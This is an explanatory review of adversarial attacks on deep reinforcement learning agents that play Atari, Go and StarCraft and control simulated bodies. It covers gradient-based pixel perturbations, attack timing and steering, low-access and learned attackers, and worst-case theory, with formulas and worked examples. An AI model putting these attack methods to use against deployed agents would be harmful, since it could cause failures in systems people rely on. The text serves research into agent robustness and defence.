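# Adversarial attacks and overfitting in deep reinforcement learning agents that play Atari, Go and StarCraft

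## What do game-playing agents learn, and in what ways can they fail?

Deep reinforcement learning trains a neural network by trial and error. A program called the agent acts in an environment and receives a numerical reward based on the results. Training adjusts the network so that the agent more often repeats actions that led to more reward. Games have been a main testing ground for the method since the early 2010s because they have scores and fixed rules, and a computer can play as many practice rounds as time allows. Much of the best-known work uses games for the Atari 2600, a home console from the late 1970s; the board game Go; and StarCraft II, a strategy game in which two players build armies and fight in real time.

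These agents play at or above expert level, but they can lose badly under conditions that would hardly affect a human player, such as an imperceptible change to the pixels, a weak opponent with an unusual strategy, or a small alteration to the game. Researchers call it an adversarial attack when someone causes such a failure deliberately, and overfitting when an agent does well in its training environments by relying on patterns that do not hold outside them.

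### The loop of observation, action and reward

At each time step, the agent receives an observation and chooses an action, and the environment returns a reward and the next observation. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) set up the Atari version of this loop, which later work has largely kept. The observation is the screen image, the action is a joystick move or button press, and the reward is the change in the game score. The agent isn't given the rules or access to the internal state of the emulator (the program that imitates the console). A reward may arrive thousands of steps after the action that earned it.

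The rule by which the agent turns an observation into an action is its policy. Training aims at a policy with the highest expected return. The return from a given step is the sum of all rewards from then on, each shrunk by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, for every step of delay:

R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Suppose the next four steps of a shooting game bring rewards of 0, 10, 0 and 30 points, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The return is then 0 + 0.9 × 10 + 0.81 × 0 + 0.729 × 30 = 30.87, compared with 40 without discounting. The 30-point reward adds only about 22 to the return because it comes three steps after the first.

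An agent's return isn't known in advance, so the agent learns to estimate it. A value function gives the expected return from a situation if the agent keeps following its policy. A Q-value gives the expected return after a particular action in that situation. The network fits both estimates to past play.

### Atari agents

The deep Q-network (DQN) of Mnih and colleagues estimates only Q-values, and its policy is to take the action with the highest estimate. The program converts each raw Atari frame, which has 210 by 160 pixels in 128 colours, to grey, then shrinks it and crops it to 84 by 84. The network receives the last four processed frames together. A single frame of Pong doesn't show which way the ball is moving, but *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, explains that several frames in a row let the network infer approximate velocity. Two layers of image filters and one layer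 of 256 units process this input, followed by one output for each available action, between 4 and 18 depending on the game. *Learning to Play* (2026), another textbook, describes the design as simpler than most networks for supervised learning, which learn from labelled examples.

Training corrects each estimate of an action's value using the reward that follows and a slightly later estimate. Suppose the network gives an action a Q-value of 2.5, the game then gives a reward of 1, and the best Q-value in the next situation is 2. With γ at 0.9, the target is 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8, so training raises the 2.5 towards 2.8. Because the target depends on the network's own estimates, errors in some estimates can cause errors in others. To make training more stable, DQN stores its most recent million frames of experience and trains on random samples from them. The agent also chooses actions at random,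 always at first and 10% of the time after the first million frames, so that it tries actions it would not choose based on its current estimates.

During training, DQN also clips rewards, so every gain counts as +1 and every loss as −1. In the shooting example, the agent would train on 0, 1, 0, 1, and the 10-point and 30-point targets would give the same reward. Clipping lets one set of training parameters work for games with very different scores, but the agent then optimises something other than the score people report.

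The agents also learn from data generated by their own play, which affects how they fail. Mnih and colleagues give the example of an agent whose best action is currently to move left, so most of its new samples will come from the left-hand side of the screen. The agent's estimates are therefore trained mostly on situations that its own play reaches, and nothing in the procedure guarantees that they are accurate elsewhere.

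Actor-critic methods train a policy directly. The network outputs a probability for each action (the actor) and an estimate of the value function (the critic). After a stretch of play, the training procedure compares the return with the critic's estimate and makes the actions just taken more probable if the return was higher, or less probable if it was lower. The difference between the return and the estimate is the "advantage" in asynchronous advantage actor-critic (A3C), the best-known early version. *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Puigdomènech Badia et al., 2016) replaced DQN's store of past experience with many copies of the game running in parallel, which gave the network varied data at any one moment. On Atari, A3C surpassed the best earlier results in half the training time, on a single machine with an ordinary multi-core processor. An A3C agent chooses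 its action at random according to the actor's probabilities, whereas a trained DQN agent picks the same action whenever it receives the same input.

People wrote all these update rules by hand. In *disco rl* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025), a second network instead learned the update rule from the experience of a large population of agents, and the learned rule outperformed many hand-written ones. The agents still used the same loop of observation, action and reward.

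### Go programs and StarCraft agents

A Go program receives the full board position, and its reward is the result of the game. Go is difficult because there are so many possible continuations, so modern programs combine a network with tree search. Given a position, the network outputs a probability for each legal move (the policy) and an estimate of who will win (the value function). The search starts from the current board and follows a line of promising moves until it reaches a position it has not yet examined. The network evaluates that position, and the program uses the result to update its estimate of every move on the line. It then repeats the process from the current board. If the network initially gives move A a high probability, but the search keeps finding strong replies to it, later lines go to move B instead. When the search ends, the program normally plays the move it has examined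 most.

The number of visits is the number of positions the program examines before a move. With a single visit, the program plays straight from the network's first guess, but it can correct many of that guess's errors if it has thousands.

Training uses self-play, in which the agent plays against copies of itself. Tree search usually finds better moves than the network would alone, so the network learns to predict the outcome of the search. It also learns from the final results to predict the winner. A better network then improves the next round of search. DeepMind's AlphaGo combined reinforcement learning with tree search to beat the champion Lee Sedol, and its successor AlphaZero learned without human games (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*).

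KataGo, an open-source engine whose current public run began in November 2020, is the most important program for research on attacks. By September 2026, volunteers had contributed more than 106 million self-play games, and the project had just moved its self-play to transformer networks, the architecture behind large language models. The project compares its networks at equal visits and estimates that each doubling of search speed is worth roughly 150 to 250 Elo points. A 200-point lead corresponds to winning about three games in four. A win rate against a Go program therefore means little without the number of visits the program had.

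StarCraft II is harder to fit into the reinforcement learning loop. A player sees only the parts of the map near their own units, so the agent must remember what it has seen and guess at the rest. Each action also specifies a command, the units that carry it out, a location, and the delay before the next action. There are far too many combinations for a network to have one output per action, as DQN does, and an agent that began with random actions would almost never find a sensible plan. AlphaStar, the StarCraft II agent that DeepMind presented in 2019, therefore began by imitating recorded human games. It then trained by reinforcement learning in matches against a league of other agents.

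### How strong these agents are

Researchers usually rate Atari agents by the human-normalised score, on which random play is 0% and a human with two hours of practice is 100%. *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists one agent, LBC, at an average of 11,236%, though a few easy games inflate this figure. It also lists LBC at about 77% on a scale where 100% is the human world record. In *AtariBench* (2026), agents trained for a single game came first on 14 of 16 games in a comparison with general-purpose models that process images and text, though each game lasted only 30 seconds. AlphaZero had already reached superhuman play in Go, and Wu and colleagues place AlphaStar at professional level or better.

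These are averages over ordinary play. According to the KataGo project, its ratings may be slightly too high because its networks play only one another. Such ratings also don't show how an agent would perform against a very different kind of opponent.

### Three ways to make an agent fail

In each case below the network's weights stay as training left them. What differs is who can change something, and what.

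**Altering the observations.** The attacker changes what the agent observes but not the game itself, and the action the agent then chooses takes effect in the real game. Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) used this method on four Atari games in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*. A perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon), limits the change. With brightness on a scale from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.01 per pixel lets the attacker shift each pixel by up to one hundredth of the distance from black to white. Without a limit, the attack would be trivial, because the attacker could blind the agent by replacing the whole image. Behzadan and Munir (2018), in *The Faults in Our π*s*, point out that a budget can also restrict how often the attacker acts, for instance to one frame in ten.

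Researchers measure an attack's effect by comparing the agent's score under attack with its score without one. Huang and colleagues averaged the score over ten games for each agent and each budget. Counting changed actions would be easier, but a wrong move may do no harm, or it may lose the game many steps later. Wu and colleagues stress this point when they distinguish these attacks from attacks on image classifiers. An attacker who controls an agent's observations can even raise its score. In one experiment described in Wu and colleagues' survey, Hussenot and colleagues perturbed the input of a DQN agent playing Space Invaders to make it follow a stronger agent's policy, and its score rose almost to that agent's level. A later section presents a formal model of how much harm the best possible attacker could do within a budget.

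In a two-player game, an attacker can play against the victim without altering its observations. The attacker usually trains an adversarial policy, an opponent whose only goal is to beat one particular agent through legal play. Because the victim stays fixed during training, reinforcement learning can search for whatever the victim handles badly. Xinyu Xing, who led Penn State's *CAREER* project on securing deep reinforcement learning (2021–2022), argued that this attack is more practical and harder to counteract than altered observations because it doesn't require control of the agent's sensors. This claim was the premise of a grant, and the project's summary gives no win rates to support it.

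The attacker's win rate against the victim measures how well the attack works. It is a poor guide to the attacker's general strength, because an adversarial policy may beat a champion program and lose to beginners. It also doesn't establish the victim's exploitability, which is how much the victim would lose to the best possible opponent, because training may have missed a better attack.

An agent can fail when a game's levels, colours, timing or rules differ from those it trained on. A researcher may make these changes, or they may arise in the ordinary course of events, but an attacker can also make them deliberately. Behzadan and Munir cite an earlier experiment of their own in which rearranging the obstacles on a road steered a self-driving agent off its intended path.

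The generalisation gap is an agent's average score on training levels minus its average score on levels never seen in training. An agent that averages 8 points on its training levels and 5 on new ones has a gap of 3. The gap is only informative alongside the scores, since an agent that averages 2 on both has no gap but plays badly everywhere. For much of the Atari literature, nobody can compute the gap. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026), for instance, takes its scores from the last tenth of training, without a separate test phase. That is a reasonable way to compare learning methods, but it doesn't show how the finished agent would cope with a changed game. "Generalise" can also describe a learning method instead of a trained agent. When Oh and colleagues report that their learned update rule generalises to unseen environments, they mean that it can train new agents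 there. The claim doesn't cover an agent that has already finished training somewhere else.

An attacker can also poison the training data, for example by falsifying rewards. This corrupts what the agent learns, which is a different problem from making a properly trained agent fail.

### What the attacker knows

Attacks on observations differ in how much access to the agent they require. A white-box attacker has the network's weights and can calculate which small change to the input will most disturb the output. A grey-box attacker has only the network's outputs and must find a harmful change by trying different inputs. A black-box attacker has neither, but can train a substitute agent on the same game, compute perturbations against it, and hope that they transfer to the victim.

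Papers use "black-box" in different ways. *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* (2026) applies it to an attacker who can query a model and read its scores, which is grey-box access in the sense used here. The number of queries matters in practice there because a commercial service may charge for each one. Huang and colleagues use the term only for an attacker without the victim's weights, and they distinguish two settings. In one, the attacker knows the training algorithm and the network's design but not its random starting weights. In the other, the attacker does not know the algorithm either. Both settings give the attacker access to the game, which is needed to train a substitute.

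An attacker's knowledge of the game is separate from its knowledge of the agent. In Behzadan and Munir's Pong example, an attacker who knows how the ball moves and sees every action the agent takes can predict the coming positions and plan a sequence of perturbations, while one who sees the actions only occasionally may not be able to plan at all. An attacker who controls the agent's opponent needs practice against the agent more than access to its weights. This requires a copy of the agent that will play many games without learning from them.

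## How can a change too small to see make an Atari agent lose?

The network in a typical Atari agent receives 84 × 84 × 4 = 28,224 brightness values at each step. If an attacker shifts each value by a thousandth of the range from black to white, each shift can slightly change the network's output. These changes mostly cancel if some raise the output and others lower it, but a white-box attacker can calculate which way to shift each value so that they add up.

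### The fast gradient sign method

Huang and colleagues adapted the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) from image classifiers to policies. The method requires a loss, a number that measures how far the network's output is from the correct answer. Frames of Pong aren't labeled with the correct action the way a classifier's training images are labeled with the correct answer, so Huang and colleagues assumed that the agent plays well and treated its preferred action as correct.

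Write x for the observation, π(a|x) for the probability that the policy gives to action a, and a* for the action with the highest probability. The loss is the cross-entropy between the policy's output and a distribution that puts all its weight on a*. This simplifies to

J(x) = −log π(a*|x)

The loss is 0.36 when the agent's preferred action has a probability of 0.7, and it rises to 1.20 if that probability falls to 0.3. An attacker who raises the loss therefore makes the agent less likely to do what it would otherwise have done.

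The next step is to find the perturbation η that raises the loss most while moving no input by more than ε. The gradient of J gives, for each input i, the rate gᵢ at which the loss rises as that input gets brighter. For small changes,

J(x + η) ≈ J(x) + η₁g₁ + η₂g₂ + η₃g₃ + …

Each input has its own term, so the attacker can choose each change separately. Where gᵢ is positive the best choice is +ε, and where it is negative the best choice is −ε. The whole perturbation is then

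η = ε × sign(∇ₓJ)

and the loss rises by about ε times the sum of the absolute gradients. The attacker gets the gradient from a single backward pass through the network. Training uses the same kind of calculation, but it adjusts the weights and leaves the image alone.

DQN needs an extra step because its policy always takes the action with the highest Q-value. That amounts to a probability of 1 for one action and 0 for the others. A tiny change in brightness hardly ever alters those numbers, so the gradient is zero for almost every input. Huang and colleagues got round this by converting the Q-values into probabilities with a softmax:

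π(a|x) = exp(Q(x,a)) / Σ exp(Q(x,b)), summed over all actions b

A softmax turns Q-values of 2.5, 2 and 1 into probabilities of about 0.55, 0.33 and 0.12, which shift when the Q-values change slightly. The attacker uses the softmax only to compute the perturbation. During the game, the agent still picks the action with the highest Q-value.

### Why small changes add up

Suppose an agent is choosing between moving up and moving down, and "up" leads by 0.5. Suppose the lead is a linear function of the 28,224 inputs, with weights of size 0.05. FGSM with ε = 0.001 shifts each input by 0.001 in whichever direction reduces the lead, so each input lowers it by 0.05 × 0.001 = 0.00005. Together, the 28,224 inputs lower it by about 1.41. The lead falls from 0.5 to about −0.91, and the agent moves down.

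If each input instead changes by the same amount but with a random sign, most of the changes cancel. The typical size of what remains grows only with the square root of the number of inputs. That square root is 168 here, so the lead moves by about 168 × 0.05 × 0.001 = 0.0084. It stays near 0.5, and the agent still moves up.

The aligned perturbation is 168 times as effective as one with random signs, although nobody could tell the two apart by looking at any one pixel. It cancels the lead at an ε of only 0.00035, while random signs would need an ε of about 0.06 to produce a typical shift of that size. The advantage grows with the number of inputs, so images are a good target because they have many.

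A real policy network isn't linear, but according to Huang and colleagues, deep networks often learn functions made of surprisingly large linear pieces, so a linear approximation is accurate enough for the attack to work.

### Other ways to limit the change

A norm measures the size of the whole perturbation. The per-pixel limit used so far limits the L∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single input. The L1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes, and the L2 norm is the square root of the sum of their squares. Huang and colleagues tested attacks limited by each of the three norms. To make the limits comparable, they set each one to the norm of a perturbation that changes every input by ε. For d inputs, this is εd in the L1 norm and ε√d in the L2 norm, or 28.2 and 0.168 in the example above.

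Under an L2 limit, the best perturbation changes each input in proportion to its gradient. Under an L1 limit, the attacker changes the inputs with the steepest gradients as much as possible. An L1 limit of 28.2 is enough to turn about 28 inputs from black to white. Against a DQN agent playing Pong, the optimal L1 perturbation added a false ball below the real one, and the agent missed the real ball and lost the point. A person looking at the altered frame could see the false ball.

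At the same ε, L1 perturbations did the most damage, partly because the L1 budget gives the attacker more options. It allows every perturbation that satisfies the per-pixel limit, as well as some that break it, such as adding a false ball.

### Results across games and training methods

Huang and colleagues attacked agents trained to play Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders with DQN, A3C or trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), an algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy. For each combination of game and algorithm, they trained five agents from different random weights and attacked up to three that scored within 80% of the best. An ε of 0.001 per pixel cut the score by half or more in many cases.

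DQN agents were the most fragile, especially in Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. All three algorithms trained the same network design, so the design can't explain the difference. Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, also found DQN more vulnerable than A3C in most of their five games, though not in Pong. They suggested that stronger agents may be more robust, since A3C generally plays Atari better than DQN. Comparing two algorithms is weak evidence for this, because DQN and A3C also differ in many other ways.

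The attacks also worked on networks whose weights the attacker had never seen. This was not guaranteed, because reinforcement learning agents each gather their own data, whereas two image classifiers can learn from the same photographs. Two good Pong agents might therefore have learned to look for different things. When Huang and colleagues used a substitute agent to craft the attack, it did less damage than one made with the victim's own weights, and less still when a different algorithm had trained the substitute. In most games the damage was still substantial, particularly at larger values of ε. L1 perturbations lost very little of their effect when transferred between algorithms. The false ball suggests why, since any competent Pong agent has to track the ball.

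Transfer isn't always this reliable. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested it on agents that control simulated bodies, and FGSM became much weaker when the attacker had to compute the perturbations using a substitute. The paper attributes this to the perturbations overfitting the substitute's policy.

### Adversarial and random noise

Random noise is an important control because an agent might fail under any disturbance, not only an adversarial one. *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies* (Kos and Song, 2017) compared random noise with FGSM on an A3C agent playing Pong. Random noise of up to 0.02 per pixel barely affected the agent, and its play degraded severely only at 0.05 or more. FGSM succeeded at far lower levels, in tests at 0.001 and 0.005.

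*Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) repeated the comparison on four games, using victims trained with A2C, a version of A3C whose parallel copies update in step. The table gives average scores, which in Pong run from −21, when the agent loses every point, to 21.

| Game | ε | No perturbation | Random noise | FGSM, guided by the critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
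| Qbert | 0.006 | 13,564 | 14,394 | 168 |
| Pong | 0.008 | 21 | 21 | −21 |
| Space Invaders | 0.014 | 634 | 459 | 150 |
| Beam Rider | 0.014 | 15,222 | 14,939 | 208 |

Random noise lowered the agent's score much only in Space Invaders, where scores vary widely from episode to episode. The same paper also tested projected gradient descent (PGD), which replaces FGSM's single step with a series of smaller ones and recomputes the gradient each time. One FGSM step already leaves an undefended agent with little score to lose, and ten PGD steps were not clearly more effective in any of the four games.

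### Choosing when to attack

The attacks described so far perturb every frame, which gives a defender many chances to notice. With ε at 0.001, Kos and Song found that perturbing only every tenth frame was not very effective, but that computing a new perturbation every tenth frame and reusing it on the nine frames in between worked as well as computing one for every frame. A perturbation evidently remains harmful for several frames after the one it was made for.

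The attacker then used the agent's own value function to choose which frames to perturb, changing a frame only if the value was above 1.4. In Pong, a value that high tends to mean that the agent is close to winning a point. This method perturbed about 120 frames per game, almost the same as the 125 from perturbing every tenth frame, but it did far more damage.

The "strategically timed" attack of Lin and colleagues uses the policy instead. At each step the attacker subtracts the probability of the agent's least preferred action from that of its most preferred action:

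c(x) = max π(a|x) − min π(a|x)

The attacker perturbs a frame only when c, the probability of the agent's most likely action minus that of its least likely, exceeds a threshold. If the actions have roughly equal probabilities, c is near zero and the choice of action probably matters little. If the best action has a probability of 0.9 and the worst 0.02, c is 0.88 and the choice probably matters. In the Pong game that Lin and colleagues use as an illustration, a perturbation at step 25, when the ball was far from the paddle, did not affect the reward. At step 84, the agent needed to go up, but the perturbation made it go down and it missed the ball.

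Lin and colleagues also replaced FGSM with a slower method that searches for a perturbation leading to a chosen action, and they chose the action the agent ranked lowest. On average over five games, attacking 25% of the time steps reduced the score as much as attacking all of them. The threshold avoids a search for the best set of time steps, which would mean comparing 2ᴸ possible schedules for a game of L steps, with every perturbation changing the frames that follow.

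### Steering an agent to a chosen situation

An agent's actions determine what happens next, so an attacker who can choose those actions can steer the agent to a target state. Lin and colleagues call this the "enchanting" attack. The attacker first trains a video model to predict future frames from the current frame and a sequence of actions. It then samples 2,000 action sequences, keeps the 400 whose predicted outcomes look most like the target state, and samples again around those. Finally, it perturbs the current frame so that the agent takes the first planned action. It replans after every step in case the agent did something else.

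For targets up to 40 steps away, the attack succeeded more than 70% of the time in three of the five games. It did worse in Seaquest and Chopper Command, where enemies appear at random and the video model predicted poorly. Unlike the timed attack, this attack perturbs every frame on the way to the target. The targets were also fairly easy. Lin and colleagues produced them by playing random actions from the starting point, which guaranteed that each was reachable. They counted an attack as successful when the final image was close enough to the target image. The experiment shows that an attacker can steer an agent, but it doesn't measure how often an attacker could steer one into a disaster.

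### Where the attacker has to be

A standard digital image stores brightness in 8 bits, which allows 256 levels about 0.0039 apart on a scale from 0 to 1. A shift of 0.001 is about a quarter of that gap, so rounding removes it. Huang and colleagues note that their perturbed images are indistinguishable from the originals once converted to 8 bits. The attack works because the agent's software rescales brightness to decimal numbers before passing it to the network, and the attacker alters those numbers. The attacker therefore needs access to the agent's software, because changing what appears on the screen could not produce so small a shift.

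*Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Tekgul, Wang and colleagues, 2021) identified another problem with FGSM. The network receives four frames at once, and FGSM computes a change to all four. By the time the newest frame arrives, the agent has already stored the other three, so the attacker would have to rewrite the agent's memory, and an attacker who could do that wouldn't need subtle perturbations. Speed is less of a problem for FGSM. It took 1.3 milliseconds against a DQN agent playing Pong, where frames are nearly 17 milliseconds apart. Slower searches, such as the one Lin and colleagues used, can't keep up with the game.

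Tekgul and colleagues prepared one fixed perturbation in advance and added it to every incoming frame. The attacker copies the victim's network, records one game, and keeps the moments when the choice of action matters most. The attacker then tests the perturbation on each moment in turn. If it fails to change the agent's action, the attacker adds the smallest extra change that would do so, then trims the result to stay within ε. The process stops when the perturbation changes the action in 95% of the recorded moments. For the DQN agent on Pong, preparing the perturbation took between half a minute and a little over two minutes, depending on the variant. Adding it to a frame took 0.027 milliseconds.

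With ε at 0.01, a fixed perturbation took this agent from 21 points to −21, as large a drop as FGSM caused. A single pattern repeated on every frame lowered its score to −19.8. One version of the attack at least halved the score in every Atari experiment once ε reached 0.004. That is about one level of an 8-bit image, and 0.01 is about two and a half, so perturbations of this size can survive rounding. These results resolve the objections about 8-bit images and memory, but the attacker still needs the victim's weights and access to the video feed.

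### Attacks that need less access

Later attacks need less knowledge of the agent. The attacker in *Minimalistic Attacks* (2019) sees only the agent's inputs and action probabilities, and may change only a few pixels, though by a large amount. Changing four pixels or fewer fooled the agents almost completely in most of the six Atari games tested. In Breakout, changing a single pixel out of 7,056 cut the scores of agents trained with each of the four algorithms by more than half.

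An attacker normally needs a copy of the game to train a substitute network. *Snooping Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Inkawhich, Chen and Li, 2019) removed that requirement with an attacker that can only watch the victim play. If the attacker sees the agent's actions, it trains a network to imitate the agent. If it sees the rewards, it trains one to predict the score still to come. If it sees only the frames, it trains one to predict the next frame, which partly reveals the agent's policy because the agent's moves show up on the screen. Perturbations computed against these networks significantly reduced the scores of Atari agents, even though predicting frames is a very different task from playing. The attacker must still be able to intercept the frames and change them.

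*SEBA* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) attacked agents trained with Rainbow, an improved form of DQN, without using their weights. The attacker can submit frames and see the resulting actions, which is grey-box access, though the paper calls it black-box. The attacker trains one network to estimate the victim's future reward under attack and another to generate perturbations that lower the estimate. At an ε of 8/255, or about 0.03, average scores fell from 34 to 10 in Freeway, from 21 to 3 in Pong, and from 8,858 to 982 in Alien. Preparation took 400,000 queries to the victim, but the finished attack needs no more. A white-box attacker trained by reinforcement learning, a type covered in the next section, lowered scores further in all three games.

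The same experiments include two gradient-based white-box attacks that only reduced Pong scores to 14 and 15 points, with a budget three times the one at which Tekgul and colleagues' FGSM attack reached −21. The attacked agents and the implementations differ, so these scores can't be used to rank the attacks. In *RoAd-RL*, Mohan, Kriegl and Schön (2026) describe this as a general problem, since most researchers write their own code and choose their own budgets and measures. Their shared test suite implements FGSM, PGD and a method that alters only the most influential inputs, so the 2017 attack is still a standard tool. They ran the suite on a lunar lander task with 8 inputs and a driving task with 25. In the linear example above, an aligned perturbation of 8 inputs is less than three times as effective as a random one, compared with 168 times for an Atari agent. Results on so few inputs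 may be weak evidence about agents that play from images.

*Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the attacker that needs the least access so far. One version reads the agents' observations but not their actions, and another can add perturbations without reading anything. Both attack teams of cooperating agents, so the result doesn't show that an attacker with equally little access could beat an Atari agent.

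Some recent work no longer tries to keep the change in each pixel small. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) argues that recent defences succeed because perturbations within a norm limit barely alter what an image shows. In a driving simulator, a perturbation with a budget of 15/255 added visible noise but didn't remove any pedestrians. The paper's attack instead uses a diffusion model, a network that generates images by removing noise step by step, to produce a different but believable frame. For example, it can remove a pedestrian from a crossing while keeping the frame consistent with earlier ones. The attack cut rewards by more than half in various environments, even against defended agents, but it assumes that the attacker has the agent's policy, knows the defences and sees the true state of the game at every moment.

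*Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation* (2025) objects that most attacks on observations require real-time access to the agent. Its attacker alters the environment instead of the video feed, making only fixed changes that could also occur in the original environment.

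## How much damage can the best possible attack on observations do?

FGSM and most other gradient attacks perturb each frame separately and ignore where the agent's new action leads. The agent's score under such an attack measures the damage from that one method, and a better attacker with the same budget might do far more.

### Greedy and planning attackers

Suppose a game lasts two steps and an attacker can make the agent take either of two actions at each step. On the first step, going up earns 1 point and leads to an open field, while going down earns 2 points and leads to the edge of a cliff. On the second step, the better action earns 10 points in either place, but the worse action earns 8 in the field and loses 50 at the cliff.

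Without an attack, the agent goes down, takes the better action at the cliff and scores 12. A greedy attacker minimizes the reward at each step. It forces the agent up, for 1 point instead of 2, and then makes it take the 8-point action in the field. The agent scores 9, a loss of 3. A planning attacker leaves the first step alone, because the agent is already heading for the cliff, and attacks only there. The agent scores 2 − 50 = −48, a loss of 60. The greedy attacker does less damage because its first move steers the agent away from the cliff, the only place where a mistake loses many points.

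Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, call greedy attacks "myopic". They sort the existing rule-of-thumb attacks into four types and prove that each can miss the strongest attack in some games. The "enchanting" attack of Lin and colleagues plans ahead, but somebody has to pick its target state.

### A decision process with false observations

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, formalized the problem as a state-adversarial Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, rewards, a discount factor and the probabilities of moving from one state to another, which depend only on the current state and action. The new model adds, for each state s, a set B(s) of the states the attacker may show the agent in place of s. If the attacker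 may change each pixel by at most ε, B(s) contains every image that such changes can produce from the true one.

At each step, the attacker replaces the true state s with a false state ŝ from the set B(s) in what the agent observes. The agent chooses its action from π(a|ŝ), but the game's next state depends on that action and on s. The model therefore leaves out attackers who alter the game's physics or play as an opponent.

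Under attack, the agent behaves like one with a different policy, as *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning* points out. Write V(s) for its expected return from state s against the strongest attacker. Then

V(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a|ŝ) Σₛ′ p(s′|s,a) [R(s,a,s′) + γV(s′)]

Here p(s′|s,a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′, and R(s,a,s′) is the reward for that move. The false state appears only inside the policy because it affects only the agent's choice. The term γV(s′) makes the attacker plan ahead. Without it, the equation describes the greedy attacker. In the cliff example, with no discounting, the field is worth 8 to the attacked agent and the cliff is worth −50. On the first step, the attacker chooses between giving the agent a total of 1 + 8 = 9 and a total of 2 − 50 = −48, so it picks the lower total, −48.

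Zhang and colleagues prove that repeatedly applying the right-hand side to any initial guess for V converges to the true values. For a game small enough to list all its states, this gives the exact worst case. Atari games have far too many states for this, so an attacker has to learn an attack instead.

### The attacker's side is ordinary reinforcement learning

If the agent's policy is fixed, the agent is part of the attacker's environment, and the attacker faces an ordinary Markov decision process. The states are those of the original game, each action is a choice of false state to show the agent, and the attacker's reward is the negative of the agent's reward. A large penalty for showing anything outside B(s) enforces the budget.

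Known results about such processes then imply that a strongest attacker exists if the agent has stopped learning and reacts only to its current observation. This attacker needs neither randomness nor memory, since the best false state to show the agent depends only on the current true state.

A small grid game in Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, shows how much damage an attack can do even with no neural network to exploit. The agent earns 1 point for reaching a target and loses 1 for entering a trap, and its policy is an exact table of the best move in every cell. The attacker can only report a neighbouring cell instead of the true one. Without an attack, the agent walks to the target. Under the strongest attack, it enters a trap repeatedly, and its total falls without limit. Perfect knowledge of the game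 doesn't protect an agent whose best move changes from one cell to the next. Gradient attacks on Atari agents also exploit a second weakness, which is that a small change in pixels can make a network misread the screen.

### Why there may be no best policy under attack

In an ordinary Markov decision process, some policy is best from every state, and it never needs to choose at random. Zhang and colleagues show that neither property is guaranteed when an attacker controls the observations. Their counterexample has three states in a ring, and in each one the agent can stay or move to the next. The agent gets 1 point for moving from state 1 or for staying in state 2 or 3, and 0 otherwise. The discount factor is 0.99, and the attacker can show the agent any of the three states.

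Without an attack, the best policy is to move on from state 1 and stay in the other two. It earns a point at every step, for a return of 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. An attacker can reduce this to 0 by showing the agent state 2 when it is in state 1, so that it stays in state 1 forever and earns nothing. The table gives the return of four policies against the strongest attacker.

| Policy | From state 1 | From state 2 | From state 3 |
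|---|---|---|---|
| Move on from 1, stay in 2 and 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always move on | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 |
| Toss a coin | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The coin-tossing agent ignores its observations, so the attacker cannot influence its actions. No deterministic policy does at least as well from all three states. Always staying does better than the coin from state 2, where it earns 100, but an agent can match that only by staying whatever the attacker shows it. It then also stays in state 1 and earns nothing there, so no single policy is best from every state.

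The theorem covers policies that use only the current observation. In the grid game, a policy with memory almost cancelled the effect of one fixed attacker. If every game starts from the same state, a designer can still rank policies by their return from that state. A later section discusses a more recent claim that an optimal robust policy can exist.

Zhang and colleagues also give a limit on the damage. Let D be the largest amount, over all states and permitted perturbations, by which an attacker can shift the agent's action probabilities. If the probabilities of two actions go from 0.7 and 0.3 to 0.6 and 0.4, the shift is 0.1. The loss from the strongest attack is then at most

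2 × [1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] × (largest reward) × D

The bound explains why some defences train an agent to keep its action probabilities steady, but it is very loose. With γ at 0.99 and a largest reward of 1, the factor in front of D is about 19,800, while the most an agent can lose in the three-state game is 100, so the bound is informative only when D is below about 0.005. A DQN agent puts all its probability on one action, so a single perturbation that changes the action makes D equal to 1.

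### SA-RL: training a network to attack

Because the attacker's problem is ordinary reinforcement learning, standard algorithms can train an attacker. Zhang and colleagues did this in 2021 with a method now known as SA-RL. A network receives the true state and outputs a change to each of the victim's inputs. The program reduces the change to fit the budget, adds it to the observation, lets the victim act, and rewards the attacking network with the negative of the victim's reward. The attacker needs many practice games against the victim but no access to its weights.

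The experiments used MuJoCo, a physics simulator in which agents learn to make simulated bodies run. Ant, a four-legged body with 111 inputs, averaged 5,687 points without an attack and 5,261 under random noise of the same size. The strongest earlier attack reduced its score to 268, which meant the body stopped moving. SA-RL, the learned attack, reduced it to −872 by making the body run backwards. On HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner with 17 inputs, the score fell from 7,117 to 489 under the earlier attack and to −660 under SA-RL. SA-RL did the most damage on all four bodies tested, though on Walker2d the score was only modestly lower than under the earlier attack (1,086 compared with 1,336).

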